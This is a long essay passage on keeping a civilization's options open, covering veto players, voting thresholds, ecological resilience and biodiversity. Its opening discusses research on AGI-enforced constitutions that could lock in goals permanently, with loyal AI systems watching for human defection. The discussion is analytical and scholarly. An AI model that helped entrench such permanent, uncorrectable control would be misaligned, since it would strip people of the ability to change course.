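People enforced every constitution in these studies. Rulers die, judges come to read the text differently, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that institutions run by AGI could avoid all three sources of change.

Such an institution could store its goals digitally in many places, with error correction, so that no local accident would destroy them. Its AI systems might still drift from those goals as they learned from experience. To prevent this, the institution could reload an original copy to judge each difficult case, or brief several copies differently and let them debate the answer. Defection would be less dangerous if loyal AI systems far outnumbered everyone else and watched for anyone building weapons or a rival institution.

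In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant world power could use AGI to enforce a constitution. The power would train an AGI to understand the text and pursue the goal of enforcing it, then design all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

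Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with uncontested power could last for millions of years, until it met a stronger alien civilization or ran out of resources. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Such an institution would require a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend.

Past hazard rates cannot set an upper limit on how long such a constitution would last. At a constant hazard of 3.8% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 2 in 100 quadrillion, and even with the falling hazard it is less than 2%. But both figures come from constitutions that ended through wars, coups, changes of leader and presidents' ambitions. If AI enforcement removed those causes, the old rates would no longer apply. MacAskill makes a similar point about history in general, comparing it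 to a roulette ball that moves unpredictably for a while but still comes to rest in one slot.

The lack of precedent is also a reason not to be confident that such an institution would last millions of years. Nobody has observed an AI-enforced constitution for even one year, and one could fail in ways that human institutions do not. A thousand copies protect against a fire at one site, but not against a mistake that all the copies share. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could halt philosophy or technological progress to avoid situations its original values do not cover. They concede that stopping technology too early could leave the institution unable to escape Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

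People might also resist before an AI enforcement system was strong enough to defend itself. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual human disempowerment for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He is discussing different scenarios, but the objection also applies while a government is still installing AI enforcement. The government would depend on human soldiers and officials during that period, so evidence from past attempts at reversal remains relevant.

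Voters could still change a constitution enforced by AI if its text let them amend it by a simple majority, because a system that enforced the text faithfully would have to carry out their amendments. The risk of irreversibility is greater when a constitution is hard to amend on paper. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer when a court can review them, and suggested that judges help old texts fit new conditions by reinterpreting them. An AGI that always applied the original meaning would prevent such reinterpretation, and officials could no longer quietly ignore an outdated clause. The written amendment rules, which seem to matter little compared with culture in Ginsburg and Melton's data, would then largely determine whether people could change the constitution.

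## Veto power and the capacity to change course

Spreading power makes it harder for one actor to eliminate everyone's options, but it also makes it harder for a society to change a bad course. Suppose five regions must all agree before the world adopts a permanent constitution. No single ruler can impose one, so each region's veto protects the options of the other four. But if the regions have already adopted a bad constitution and must all agree to replace it, one region that profits from it can keep everyone else under it.

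### What every veto player would accept

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change, such as a president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a governing coalition. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, assumes that each player has an ideal policy and accepts any change that brings policy closer to it. The changes that all of them would accept form the "winset" of the status quo. If the winset is empty, the policy stays as it is.

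Suppose the top tax rate is 20%. One governing party would like 30%, so it accepts anything between 20% and 40%. Its coalition partner would like 50% and accepts anything between 20% and 80%. The winset, the range both accept, is 20% to 40%, and whoever writes the proposal can choose within it. The first party would propose 30% and the second 40%. If a third party with an ideal of 24% joins the coalition, it rejects anything above 28%, and the winset shrinks to 20% to 28%. If the third party wanted 15% instead, there would be no change that all three accept.

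The capacity to change policy depends on how far apart the players' ideals are as well as on how many players there are. Parties with ideals of 30% and 50% cannot agree to change a rate between the two, because any change would move it further from one party's ideal. If the second party's ideal moves to 70%, they cannot agree to change any rate between 30% and 70%. But adding a player whose ideal lies between those of two existing players makes no difference, because the new player accepts every change that both of them accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed".

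Counting the vetoes in a constitution can mislead. A French president can refuse to sign government ordinances, but this hardly matters when the president and the parliamentary majority want the same things. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, so the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Voting rules within a body also affect which policies can replace the status quo. If a parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members and a third of them are absent, more than three-quarters of those present must vote in favour.

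According to the theory, veto players can abandon a policy they all dislike if they want to move in the same direction, however many of them there are. A policy gets stuck when every possible change would hurt at least one of them. A path that is bad for a civilization may still benefit someone with a veto, like the ruling family with its salt monopoly.

### An index of political constraints

*The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (Henisz, 2000) used a similar model to score up to 157 countries between 1960 and 1994. A country scores 0 if its executive can change policy at will, and the score approaches 1 as change becomes harder.

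Henisz placed policies on a line from 0 to 1 and assumed that the players' positions and the status quo are random. With an executive and one independent legislature, he spaced the two players and the status quo evenly at ¼, ½ and ¾, which allows six possible orders. In two of the orders, the status quo lies between the players, so they cannot agree on any change and the constraint is 1. In the other four, they agree on a range covering half the line, and the constraint is ½. The average is (2 × 1 + 4 × ½)/6 = 2/3. Further independent vetoes raise the average to 4/5, 13/15 and 19/21, so each adds less than the one before.

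The score falls if one party controls several of these bodies, but it falls less if that party's majority is narrow. In 1990 the president's party in Guyana held 42 of 53 legislative seats, and the country scored 0.24. After an election brought in a new governing party with a smaller majority, the score rose to 0.37.

Results depend heavily on which bodies count as veto players. Tsebelis treats Britain as having only one, the governing party. Henisz's index gave Britain 0.74 for the early 1990s, largely because he counted the courts as an independent veto. When a second version accounted for which governments had appointed the judges, Britain scored only 0.29. NBER's *Political Constraint Dataset (POLCON)* says the index has clear rules but rests on strong assumptions about each actor's veto power.

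### What the tests found

The main test of the theory is Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), which counted important laws on working time and conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments passed fewer of these laws when they had more veto players and when those players were further apart ideologically. The European Union's history fits this pattern. After its members replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting in 1987, they introduced hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

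Other evidence is less favourable to Tsebelis's veto player theory. The political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis replies that most important laws need support from both parties anyway, because a minority of senators can block a vote by filibuster unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the result was known. *No Irish Need Apply?* (2010) tested the theory on Irish laws from 1949 to 2000 and found that Ireland's parties and institutions conflict with the theory's basic tenets. Researchers also have to work out what each veto player wants, and Ganghof (2003) distinguishes studies that try to measure these preferences from those that assume them.

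The number of laws a country passes is a poor measure of whether it corrects its mistakes. Two studies that Tsebelis summarises give more direct evidence, and in both, vetoes preserved good and bad policies alike. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players tended to continue whatever budget pattern they already had. Italy had high debt and kept running high deficits, while Switzerland had low debt and kept its deficits low. Countries with single-party governments could move away from their old pattern in either direction. Daniel Treisman studied inflation in 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s and found that federal systems preserved low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in developing ones.

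Henisz found that, with other influences held constant, countries scoring one standard deviation higher on constraints grew 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year faster, depending on the statistical method. His explanation is that investors are more willing to fund long-lived projects if a government cannot suddenly change the rules. *Institutions, Volatility and Investment* estimates that Poland and Argentina would have received less than half as much investment if their productivity growth had not become steadier after they adopted strong constraints on the executive.

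These are average benefits, and a country can enjoy them for decades and still be unable to fix a particular mistake. Henisz himself cites German labour-market reform and Brazilian fiscal reform as cases where checks kept bad policies in place.

Vetoes can also redirect change without preventing it. Tsebelis argues that judges and officials gain freedom when legislators cannot agree to overrule them, and cites the US Supreme Court's decision to desegregate schools. He expects some presidential regimes with many veto players to collapse because they cannot adapt to shocks. This resembles the earlier finding that countries tend to discard constitutions that are hard to amend.

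### Vetocracy and the Madisonian reply

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls the United States a "vetocracy", a system ruled by veto. In Persuasion's *Vetocracy and the Undermining of American Global Power*, he complains that its political system lets many players stop things but has few ways to force a collective decision. In 2023, for example, Kevin McCarthy needed 15 ballots to become Speaker of the House, and agreed that any single member could call a vote to remove him. A member soon did, which left the House without a leader and unable to act. In *Vetocracy and Climate Adaptation* (2022), he also blames vetoes for the failure of environmental legislation.

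According to a summary from the John Locke Foundation, Fukuyama thinks the separation of powers works well only if opponents trust one another enough to compromise. Without that trust, courts, committees, regulators and interest groups can all block measures, and too few people can get anything done. AEI's *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress* makes the same criticism of federal agencies, state legislatures and local governments.

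The classic reply comes from the Federalist Papers, essays published in 1787 and 1788 in support of the US Constitution. James Madison thought that putting all powers in the same hands was tyranny, and wanted each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others. Alexander Hamilton accepted that a presidential veto would stop some good laws, but thought the benefit of stopping bad ones outweighed this. Even The American Interest, a magazine that Fukuyama chaired, credited checks and balances with restraining some of President Trump's worst instincts, while warning that vetocracy causes other problems in the long run.

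Hamilton argued that a veto is worth having because blocking bad laws makes up for losing a few good ones. That is a good trade if a law that fails this year can pass next year with little harm in the meantime, but a bad one if delay does lasting damage, as when a shared aquifer is running dry. The case for a veto is strongest when a proposal would be hard to undo, such as a law abolishing elections, and weaker when the next parliament could repeal it.

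### Two kinds of mistake

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how organisations combine the judgements of people who make mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one of several decision-makers can approve it. Polyarchies accept more projects, both good and bad. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added committees and worked out how much consensus these should require, given the losses from rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones.

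The same reasoning applies to vetoes. Suppose five bodies vote independently on two kinds of proposal. Each body has a 0.8 probability of approving a good reversal, one that would take the civilization off a bad path, and a 0.3 probability of approving a harmful irreversible step.

| Approvals needed | Good reversal passes | Harmful irreversible step passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 83% |
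| 2 of 5 | 99% | 47% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 94% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 33% | 0.2% |

Under unanimity, the good reversal passes with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33 and the harmful step with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.002. Raising a single threshold blocks more harmful steps but also more good reversals. The civilization could instead use two thresholds, requiring unanimity to enter an irreversible commitment and a majority to leave a reversible one. It would take 0.2% of the harmful steps and make 94% of the good reversals.

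Repeated votes strengthen the case for this asymmetry, because an irreversible step has to pass only once. If somebody proposes the harmful step every year and the bodies judge it afresh each time, it has an 83% chance of passing within ten years under majority rule. The chance under unanimity is 22% over a century. A good reversal proposed every year would pass after about three years on average, even under unanimity.

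That last figure is too optimistic if a body opposes the reversal because it profits from the status quo. That body will vote no every year, so the reversal will never pass under unanimity. Under majority rule, the other four bodies would still pass it 82% of the time.

Adding more bodies can reduce both mistakes at once. With 25 independent bodies of the same quality, a majority passes over 99.9% of good reversals and under 2% of harmful steps. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, discusses an engineering theorem that enough unreliable components can form a completely reliable system, but points out that this takes infinitely many components and therefore infinite cost.

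Tsebelis warns constitution-writers against trying to achieve both stability and change, but he allows for different rules in different areas. The United States, for instance, leaves monetary policy to one independent agency, while ordinary laws need the agreement of the House, the Senate and usually the president.

### Why decisions do not arrive labelled

A rule with two thresholds works only if somebody can tell which proposals are reversible. If officials wrongly label 10% of harmful irreversible steps as reversible, those steps need only a majority, and the overall chance that a harmful irreversible step passes rises from 0.2% to 1.8%. Supporters of a step also have a reason to describe it as reversible, so the mislabelled proposals may include the most dangerous ones.

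Irreversible outcomes often result from many decisions that were each reversible. A government might license a thousand wells one at a time, each under a revocable permit, and find that together they have emptied an aquifer that does not refill. A decision can also become harder to undo after the vote, as the old commercial code did when it spread from town to town.

Leaving a commitment can also be irreversible. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but President George W. Bush took the country out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. Whether someone considers the easier decision the more dangerous one depends on whether they think the treaty restrained an arms race or prevented a necessary defence.

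The civilization could treat every proposal as irreversible until its supporters show how a later majority could undo it and what that would take. This would catch some mislabelled steps, but good reversals whose supporters could not prove their case would need unanimity, and only 33% of them would pass. Good irreversible steps would face the same obstacle. Whoever judges the proof would gain a great deal of power, because deciding that a proposal is irreversible gives each of the five bodies a veto over it.

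### The effective number of decision-makers

The five bodies in the example have equal power and judge independently. To measure the diversity of decision-makers when power is unequal, we can use the effective number of independent actors:

N = 1/(sum of squared shares)

Five bodies with 20% of the power each give N = 1/(5 × 0.2²) = 5. If one has 60% and the other four have 10% each, N = 1/(0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5. Henisz measures how divided a legislature is with a figure roughly equal to 1 minus the sum of squared shares, so his figures for Guyana imply that its effective number of parties rose from about 1.5 to 2.2. Calculating N for a civilization requires first choosing whether to use shares of population, wealth, weapons or something else, and the result could differ widely depending on that choice.

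A civilization can have a high effective number without anyone holding a veto. A hundred self-governing cities can each try policies without the others' consent, which keeps many ways of life going and lets cities copy what works. But this independence is dangerous if any one city could take a step that irreversibly harms them all. When one approval out of five is enough, the harmful step goes ahead 83% of the time. Independent decision-makers therefore protect a civilization's options only if they can block such steps by one another.

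Shared advisers reduce the effective number even when all bodies have equal power. If three of five equal bodies always follow the same adviser, they act as one body with 60% of the power, and N falls from 5 to 1/(0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 2.3. In the table, all five bodies follow one adviser on some decisions and judge independently on the rest, and the adviser makes mistakes as often as a single body does.

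| Decisions on which all five follow the adviser | Effective number | Harmful step passes under unanimity | Good reversal passes under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.2% | 94% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 3% | 93% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 15% | 87% |
| All | 1 | 30% | 80% |

The effective numbers here come from a more general formula. Instead of summing squared shares, it multiplies the two shares in each ordered pair of bodies by each other and by the correlation between the bodies' judgements, then adds up the results. Each body is also paired with itself, with a correlation of 1. For n bodies with equal shares and the same correlation r between any two of them, the effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred bodies count as about two.

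Slight dependence increases the risk of a harmful step much more than it reduces the effective number. When the bodies follow the adviser on a tenth of decisions, the effective number falls by less than a third, but the chance that unanimity lets the harmful step through becomes 13 times as high. Unanimity is so safe in the original example because five separate mistakes rarely coincide, but a shared adviser can cause all five at once.

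The adviser could be a ministry, a news agency or an AI model that all five bodies consult, which is one reason concentration in the AI industry matters. A shared appointing authority can have a similar effect. Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions* reports Sah and Stiglitz's finding that organisations that choose managers centrally are more likely to end up with extremes, because one selector's mistakes affect every post.

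To estimate how correlated the veto-holding bodies' errors are, researchers would have to compare their mistakes, not just how often they agree. Five courts that always agree may share a bad source, or they may all have read good evidence carefully. If the courts are independent, one court's error on a case should not make the others more likely to err on it. Researchers can test this only on past cases where people later learned which decisions were wrong, and few such cases involve steps that a civilization can take only once.

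## Resilience, adaptive capacity and evolvability

Veto rules affect what a society can decide to do, but societies also face droughts, epidemics and invasions they did not choose. For over fifty years, ecologists have studied how living systems survive such shocks, and one of the field's founding papers recommends keeping options open.

### Recovering quickly and surviving at all

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished stability from resilience, which his colleagues had usually treated as one property. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster the system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as the size of shock a system can absorb while keeping its basic structure and functions.

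His best-known example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks fir trees in eastern Canada. It is usually very rare, but it has had six major outbreaks since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch. When several dry years coincide with plenty of mature fir, the budworm multiplies too fast for its predators to control and kills most of the mature fir. Spruce and birch then recover, and young fir grows back. The forest has low stability because its populations fluctuate widely, but these fluctuations keep all the species in it, which makes it highly resilient.

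The Great Lakes fisheries had the opposite combination. Before 1930, crews fished sturgeon, herring and whitefish intensively, and catches stayed high for a long time before collapsing suddenly. None of these populations showed signs of recovery after fishing eased. Holling warned that managing a resource for the largest steady yield can reduce resilience.

Suppose one town recovers within a year from losing up to 20% of a harvest, but its people leave for good after any larger loss. Another town takes five years to recover, but can survive losses of up to 60%. If 5% of years bring a loss above 20% and 0.1% bring a loss above 60%, the first town has a 0.6% chance of lasting a century and the second has a 90% chance, ignoring shocks that strike during a recovery. A measure based only on speed of recovery would rank the first town higher, even though it is far less likely to survive.

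Holling proposed measuring resilience by the range of conditions from which a system returns to its usual pattern, and by how much the forces acting on it would have to change before every path led to extinction. He admitted that researchers would rarely know enough about a system to calculate either. But he thought managers could still design systems to absorb surprises without predicting them.

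### Adapting and transforming

*Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) applied these ideas to people and the environments they depend on, and split resilience into four aspects. Suppose a republic stays democratic as long as at least 40% of its people trust the courts, and 55% do now.

- Latitude is how far the system can change and still recover. Here trust can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, a range of 60 points.
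- Precariousness is how close the system is to the threshold, which is 15 points away.
- Resistance is how hard the system is to move. If each scandal costs five points of trust, a fourth scandal would take the republic past the threshold.
- Panarchy is the influence of larger and smaller systems. A war abroad might raise the threshold to 50%, leaving the republic only five points above it.

Adaptability is people's capacity to manage resilience. In the example, citizens could rebuild trust, make each scandal less damaging, lower the threshold or protect the country from events abroad. Walker and colleagues advise against measuring the aspects separately because they depend on one another, but think people can usefully judge them qualitatively.

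Transformability is the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when the existing one becomes untenable. In south-eastern Zimbabwe, decades of cattle ranching had damaged the rangeland. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, many separate ranches became a few wildlife conservancies, which removed the cattle and fences and earned money from tourism and hunting. A measure of the ranches' resilience would have recorded this change only as a failure, although people in the region had found another way to make a living.

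Walker and colleagues see a tension between protecting a good system from shocks and preparing to replace it. They suggest that varied skills, occupations and institutions help people transform a system, and that some of the same attributes help them adapt.

Variety helps against a shock only if its parts react differently. Ecologists use the term response diversity for the range of ways in which species that do the same job respond to the same change. Suppose two regions each grow four crops of equal size, and a drought and a flood each strike in 10% of years but never in the same year. In the first region, drought destroys all four crops and floods do no harm. In the second, drought destroys two and floods destroy the other two. Both regions harvest 90% of a full crop on average, but the first harvests nothing in one year out of ten, while the second always harvests at least half. Counting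 crops misses this difference because both regions have four. Like the effective number of decision-makers, response diversity depends on whether failures coincide.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

A system that is losing resilience may recover more slowly from small shocks before a large one overwhelms it. Researchers call this critical slowing down. They often picture a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl more slowly as the bowl becomes shallower.

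In a simple model, a society's distance from its normal condition each year is *a* times last year's distance, plus a new random shock. If *a* is 0.5, only 12.5% of a shock remains after three years. If *a* rises to 0.9, 73% remains. Each year then resembles the previous one more closely, and the correlation between successive years rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The effects of successive shocks also accumulate, which makes the variance about four times as large. Researchers can look for both changes without knowing where the threshold is.

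Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for signs of declining resilience in the south-western United States between about AD 500 and 1300. They estimated yearly building activity from tree rings in old timbers, which show when people felled the trees. They examined the periods before five transformations in which people changed their settlements, architecture and pottery. The correlation in building activity from one year to the next rose before four of the five, and they estimated a 0.4% probability of such a pattern occurring by chance. Variance also rose. Climate alone did not explain the transformations, because poor years for maize had occurred throughout the period without causing one.

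The exception was the last transformation, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region. The indicators showed no clear trend beforehand, and the climate worsened sharply during the final collapse in construction. The lack of a trend may be noise in a short series, but the society may also have suffered a sudden shock, which can push a society past a threshold even if its resilience has not been declining.

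Every period in the study ended in a transformation, so the results do not show how often the same signs would appear without one. Tree-felling is only an indirect sign of how people felt about their society. Slowing down is a sign of coming change, but not of whether that change will reduce future choice, and a transformation that lets people try new ways of living may increase it.

### Whether states become more fragile with age

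*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) studied premodern states using the survival methods that medical researchers apply to patients. In its main database of 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. A second database of 291 political units gave similar results, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). In humans, by contrast, the risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age.

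The risk that a constitution is replaced seems mostly to fall with age, which can happen just because fragile constitutions end first. That effect cannot explain a risk that rises with age, as it does in the data on states. Either some states became more fragile as they aged, or the data leave out many states that failed young. The second explanation is possible because the database draws largely on surveys of empires and large states, and a state that fell after ten years may never have grown large enough to be included.

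The definition of an ending is also broad. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), the dates reflect rough expert agreement, and endings include dynastic changes in China and Rome's move from republic to empire. A new ruling family therefore counts the same as the collapse of all government. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also recorded a stricter version, described in its *Key concepts*, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

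The study suggests possible causes of declining resilience, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. But in an interview for Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer said the statistics do not show why states ended. He also said the form of government made very little difference to survival, and that modern technology and trade may make today's states more stable. The Resilience article replies that the same connections can spread a crisis from one country to another.

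Repeated shocks may also strengthen a population. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* found that population downturns made the survivors more resilient to later ones. It speculates that people learned more about their land and built stronger networks for sharing knowledge. This is compatible with ageing states, because a state can fall while the people it ruled become better at coping with shocks.

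The end of a state can increase the choice its people have. *Resilience* notes that many premodern states were predatory, and that most people became more prosperous after some of them collapsed. A state's age is therefore some guide to how likely it is to survive, but not to how many futures are open to its people.

### How robustness can help evolution

Evolvability is a system's capacity to produce useful new variants that can be inherited. It seems to conflict with robustness, because mutations that hardly affect an organism give natural selection little to act on. *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability* describes how the biologist Andreas Wagner resolved this paradox by distinguishing the robustness of a genotype, the inherited sequence, from that of a phenotype, the form or function it produces.

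Wagner studied RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical units that folds into a shape. The sequence of units is the genotype, and the shape is the phenotype. Many sequences fold into the same shape, and they often form a "neutral network" in which a series of single mutations can turn one sequence into another without changing the shape at any step.

Suppose every sequence has ten possible mutations. A fragile shape is produced by only one sequence, and all ten mutations change the shape, so evolution can reach at most ten new shapes in one step. A robust shape is produced by 100 sequences, each with eight mutations that preserve the shape and two that change it. A single molecule with the robust shape can reach at most two new shapes in one step, but a population spread across all 100 sequences has 200 shape-changing mutations available, which could lead to as many as 200 new shapes. This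 advantage depends on different sequences leading to different new shapes. If every sequence led to the same two, the whole population could reach only those two.

According to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, the 1.1 trillion possible RNA sequences of length 20 fold into only 11,218 shapes, and a few mutations can turn almost any shape into almost any other. Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008) report in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed* that, in the few molecular cases studied, shapes that more sequences fold into were both more robust and more evolvable. Evolvability here means access to new shapes, whether or not they are useful.

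In a society, the counterpart of a neutral network is a set of different institutions that do the same job equally well. Suppose twenty cities provide equally good health care, some through public hospitals, others through insurance funds or cooperatives. If a new disease requires everyone to share medical records, the public hospitals may find this easy, while the cooperatives may be better at organising home care. Merging the three systems into one would leave today's care unchanged but remove some of the ways it could change later.

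Two present-day institutions with the same results can lead to different futures, so treating them as one could underestimate how much choice a civilization has. This is a reason not to ignore near-duplicates completely. Grouping similar options still makes sense for the end states under policy P, because nothing comes after them.

### An official indicator of maintained options

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature for governments, lists 18 kinds of contribution that nature makes to people. The last is "maintenance of options", which covers the capacity of ecosystems, habitats, species and genotypes to keep options open for a good quality of life. Faith (2021), in *Valuation and Appreciation of Biodiversity*, explains that IPBES tracks part of this capacity by phylogenetic diversity, a measure he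 proposed in 1992.

Phylogenetic diversity is the total length of the branches that connect a set of species on the evolutionary tree, usually measured in millions of years. Suppose a tree has four living species. D separated from the others 100 million years ago, C separated from the ancestor of A and B 40 million years ago, and A and B separated 10 million years ago. The branches that lead to a single species are 10 million years long for A, 10 for B, 40 for C and 100 for D. A and B also share a branch of 30, and A, B and C share one of 60, so the total is 250 million years.

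| Species lost | Branch length remaining | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 4% |
| C | 210 | 16% |
| A and B | 200 | 20% |
| D | 150 | 40% |

Losing the single species D removes twice as much branch length as losing both A and B. Losing A alone removes 10 units, but if B is already extinct, losing A removes 40, because their shared branch disappears too.

IPBES reports expected losses, which also account for the risk of extinction. If D has a 10% chance of dying out, the expected loss is 10. If A and B each have a 50% chance of dying out, and their extinctions are independent, the expected loss is 5 + 5 + 0.25 × 30 = 17.5. If a single disease would kill both or neither, the expected loss rises to 25. The IPBES global assessment used this indicator to report that nature's capacity to maintain options had declined since 1970.

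The indicator is based on the assumption that species separated by more evolutionary time have more distinct features, and that any of these features might prove useful, so it does not require a list of future uses. Related species often share useful features. For example, traditional healers in Nepal, New Zealand and South Africa independently used the same medicinal property of related plants. Useful features have also been found in unexpected parts of the tree of life. One caterpillar can eat through plastic, and a spider venom may yield a drug against brain damage from strokes.

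Faith describes a test in which he and other researchers treated the known human uses of plants in South Africa's Cape region as if nobody had discovered them yet. Conserving phylogenetic diversity would have kept significantly more opportunities to discover these uses. This supports the assumption, but the evidence comes from one region and from uses that people had already found. Future medicine or engineering might need quite different features.

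Branches of equal length also count equally, even if one lineage changed far more than the other, or if one leads to a crop and the other to a parasite. The measure reflects reachable futures more than usable ones, since a plant's chemistry helps nobody until someone studies it. It is a poor guide to what an ecosystem needs now. Faith distinguishes the option value of variety, a kind of investment in future discoveries, from its insurance value, which comes from helping nature respond to environmental change. He cites an analysis in which conserving species for their local functions could reduce phylogenetic diversity worldwide, so pursuing one value can harm the other.

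Societies have no single family tree to base a similar indicator for institutions on, although languages could provide a rough one. The idea of giving priority to variants with no close relatives would still apply. If three countries copied their court systems from one another and a fourth developed its own, losing the fourth country's system would probably remove more distinctive ideas than losing one of the other three.

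### How far the analogy holds

Bad systems can be resilient too. Walker and colleagues point out that people may need to overcome a system's resilience to improve it, as when a lake stays murky and full of toxic algae. In societies, the Pueblo study lists three forces that stabilise the existing order: elites who benefit from it, reluctance to abandon past investments, and pressure to agree with the majority. All three could keep a dictatorship in power. The end states under policies P and Q are maximally resilient because the civilization never leaves them, so we cannot use resilience to determine which policy preserves more choice.

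Resilience is more useful as a measure of particular institutions than of a whole society. To keep its options open, a civilization needs resilient elections, courts and archives, but also policies that are easy to replace. A single score for the whole society would combine the resilience of its institutions with that of its policies, so it could rise when a bad policy became harder to remove.

The budworm forest also survives by losing most of its mature fir. A government that accepted mass deaths because the population would recover would be resilient in Holling's sense, but people have interests of their own and don't exist just to keep a system going.

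Natural selection has no goals, so it cannot preserve a feature just because descendants might need it. People can prepare for future needs by storing seeds that no farmer wants and keeping plans for a crisis that has not happened. In northern Wisconsin, residents and scientists imagined four futures for their region, including a tourist theme park and a recovery led by Native American tribes, and the local media debated them. Planning also lets people look for rare solutions that blind variation would seldom find. For example, 95% of RNA sequences of length 20 fold into just 10% of the possible shapes, so random changes to a sequence would seldom produce the other shapes.

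But societies can also stop variation in ways nature cannot. Mutations continue however well adapted an organism is, while a secure government can ban experiments or require every city to use the same system. In the RNA example, forcing the whole population to use one of the 100 sequences would leave the shape unchanged but cut the ways to reach a different shape from 200 to two. Wagner's result therefore applies to a robust society only if that society lets people do the same job in different ways.

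The argument for keeping some failures local applies better to civilizations. Holling describes an experiment with a predatory mite and its prey, another mite. When both could move freely through a small enclosure, their numbers swung more and more widely. When the researchers added barriers, both species persisted, because mites from elsewhere could resettle places where a population had died out. *Community Resilience to Climate Change* similarly argues that small-scale transformation supports resilience on a larger scale. Self-governing cities that copy what works elsewhere have the same protection, but only if the damage stays in one place, and a new pathogen or a change in the atmosphere could cross every border at once.

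## Why preserving choice requires closing some options

No policy can keep every option open, because using some options destroys others. A civilization that wants to keep its other futures open may have to stop people from making dangerous new pathogens, even though this closes an option. Similarly, a constitution that forbids abolishing elections for good removes an option from today's majority, but it prevents that majority from taking the vote away from later ones.

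A civilization could in principle keep a dangerous option forever without using it, so closing it is worthwhile only if somebody might use it by accident or out of malice, as with the doomsday machine.

### When giving up options pays

Suppose a civilization has ten futures open to it, and each year brings a 1% risk of an absorbing state, one that nobody can leave, such as extinction. The chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so 3.7 futures remain open on average. Suppose people could cut the yearly risk to 0.1% by permanently giving up two of the ten. The average number still open after a century would then be 8 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 7.2.

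| Years from now | Average number open if people keep all ten | Average number open if people give up two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 25 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 2.9 |

The sacrifice leaves more futures open than doing nothing only over horizons longer than about 25 years, and only if it lowers the risk enough. If the yearly risk fell only to 0.9%, 3.2 futures would remain after a century, fewer than if people had done nothing. To break even over a century, the sacrifice would have to lower the yearly risk to about 0.78%.

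The danger might also pass by itself. If the yearly risk fell to 0.1% after 20 years anyway, doing nothing would leave 7.5 futures after a century, which is better than permanently giving up two. Closing the two for only those 20 years would be better still, leaving 9.0.

Comparing the closing of options only with doing nothing can justify terrible policies. A world dictatorship that kept only one future open, at a yearly risk of 0.1%, would score 0.37 after a thousand years, about 850 times the score for keeping all ten open. It looks bad only when compared with the milder policy, which is equally safe and scores 2.9. The averages also treat all ten futures as equally important, and people who had hoped for one of the two abandoned futures would dispute that.

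### Binding oneself and binding others

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed closing an option for one person. English law would not enforce a contract in which someone sold himself as a slave, and Mill approved, although he generally opposed interfering with people's choices for their own good. He thought we should leave people alone because their choosing something is evidence that they find it at least bearable. A slave who stays gives no such evidence, since he cannot leave. Mill concluded that liberty does not include being "free not to be free". The philosopher Robert Nozick later disagreed, and thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery.

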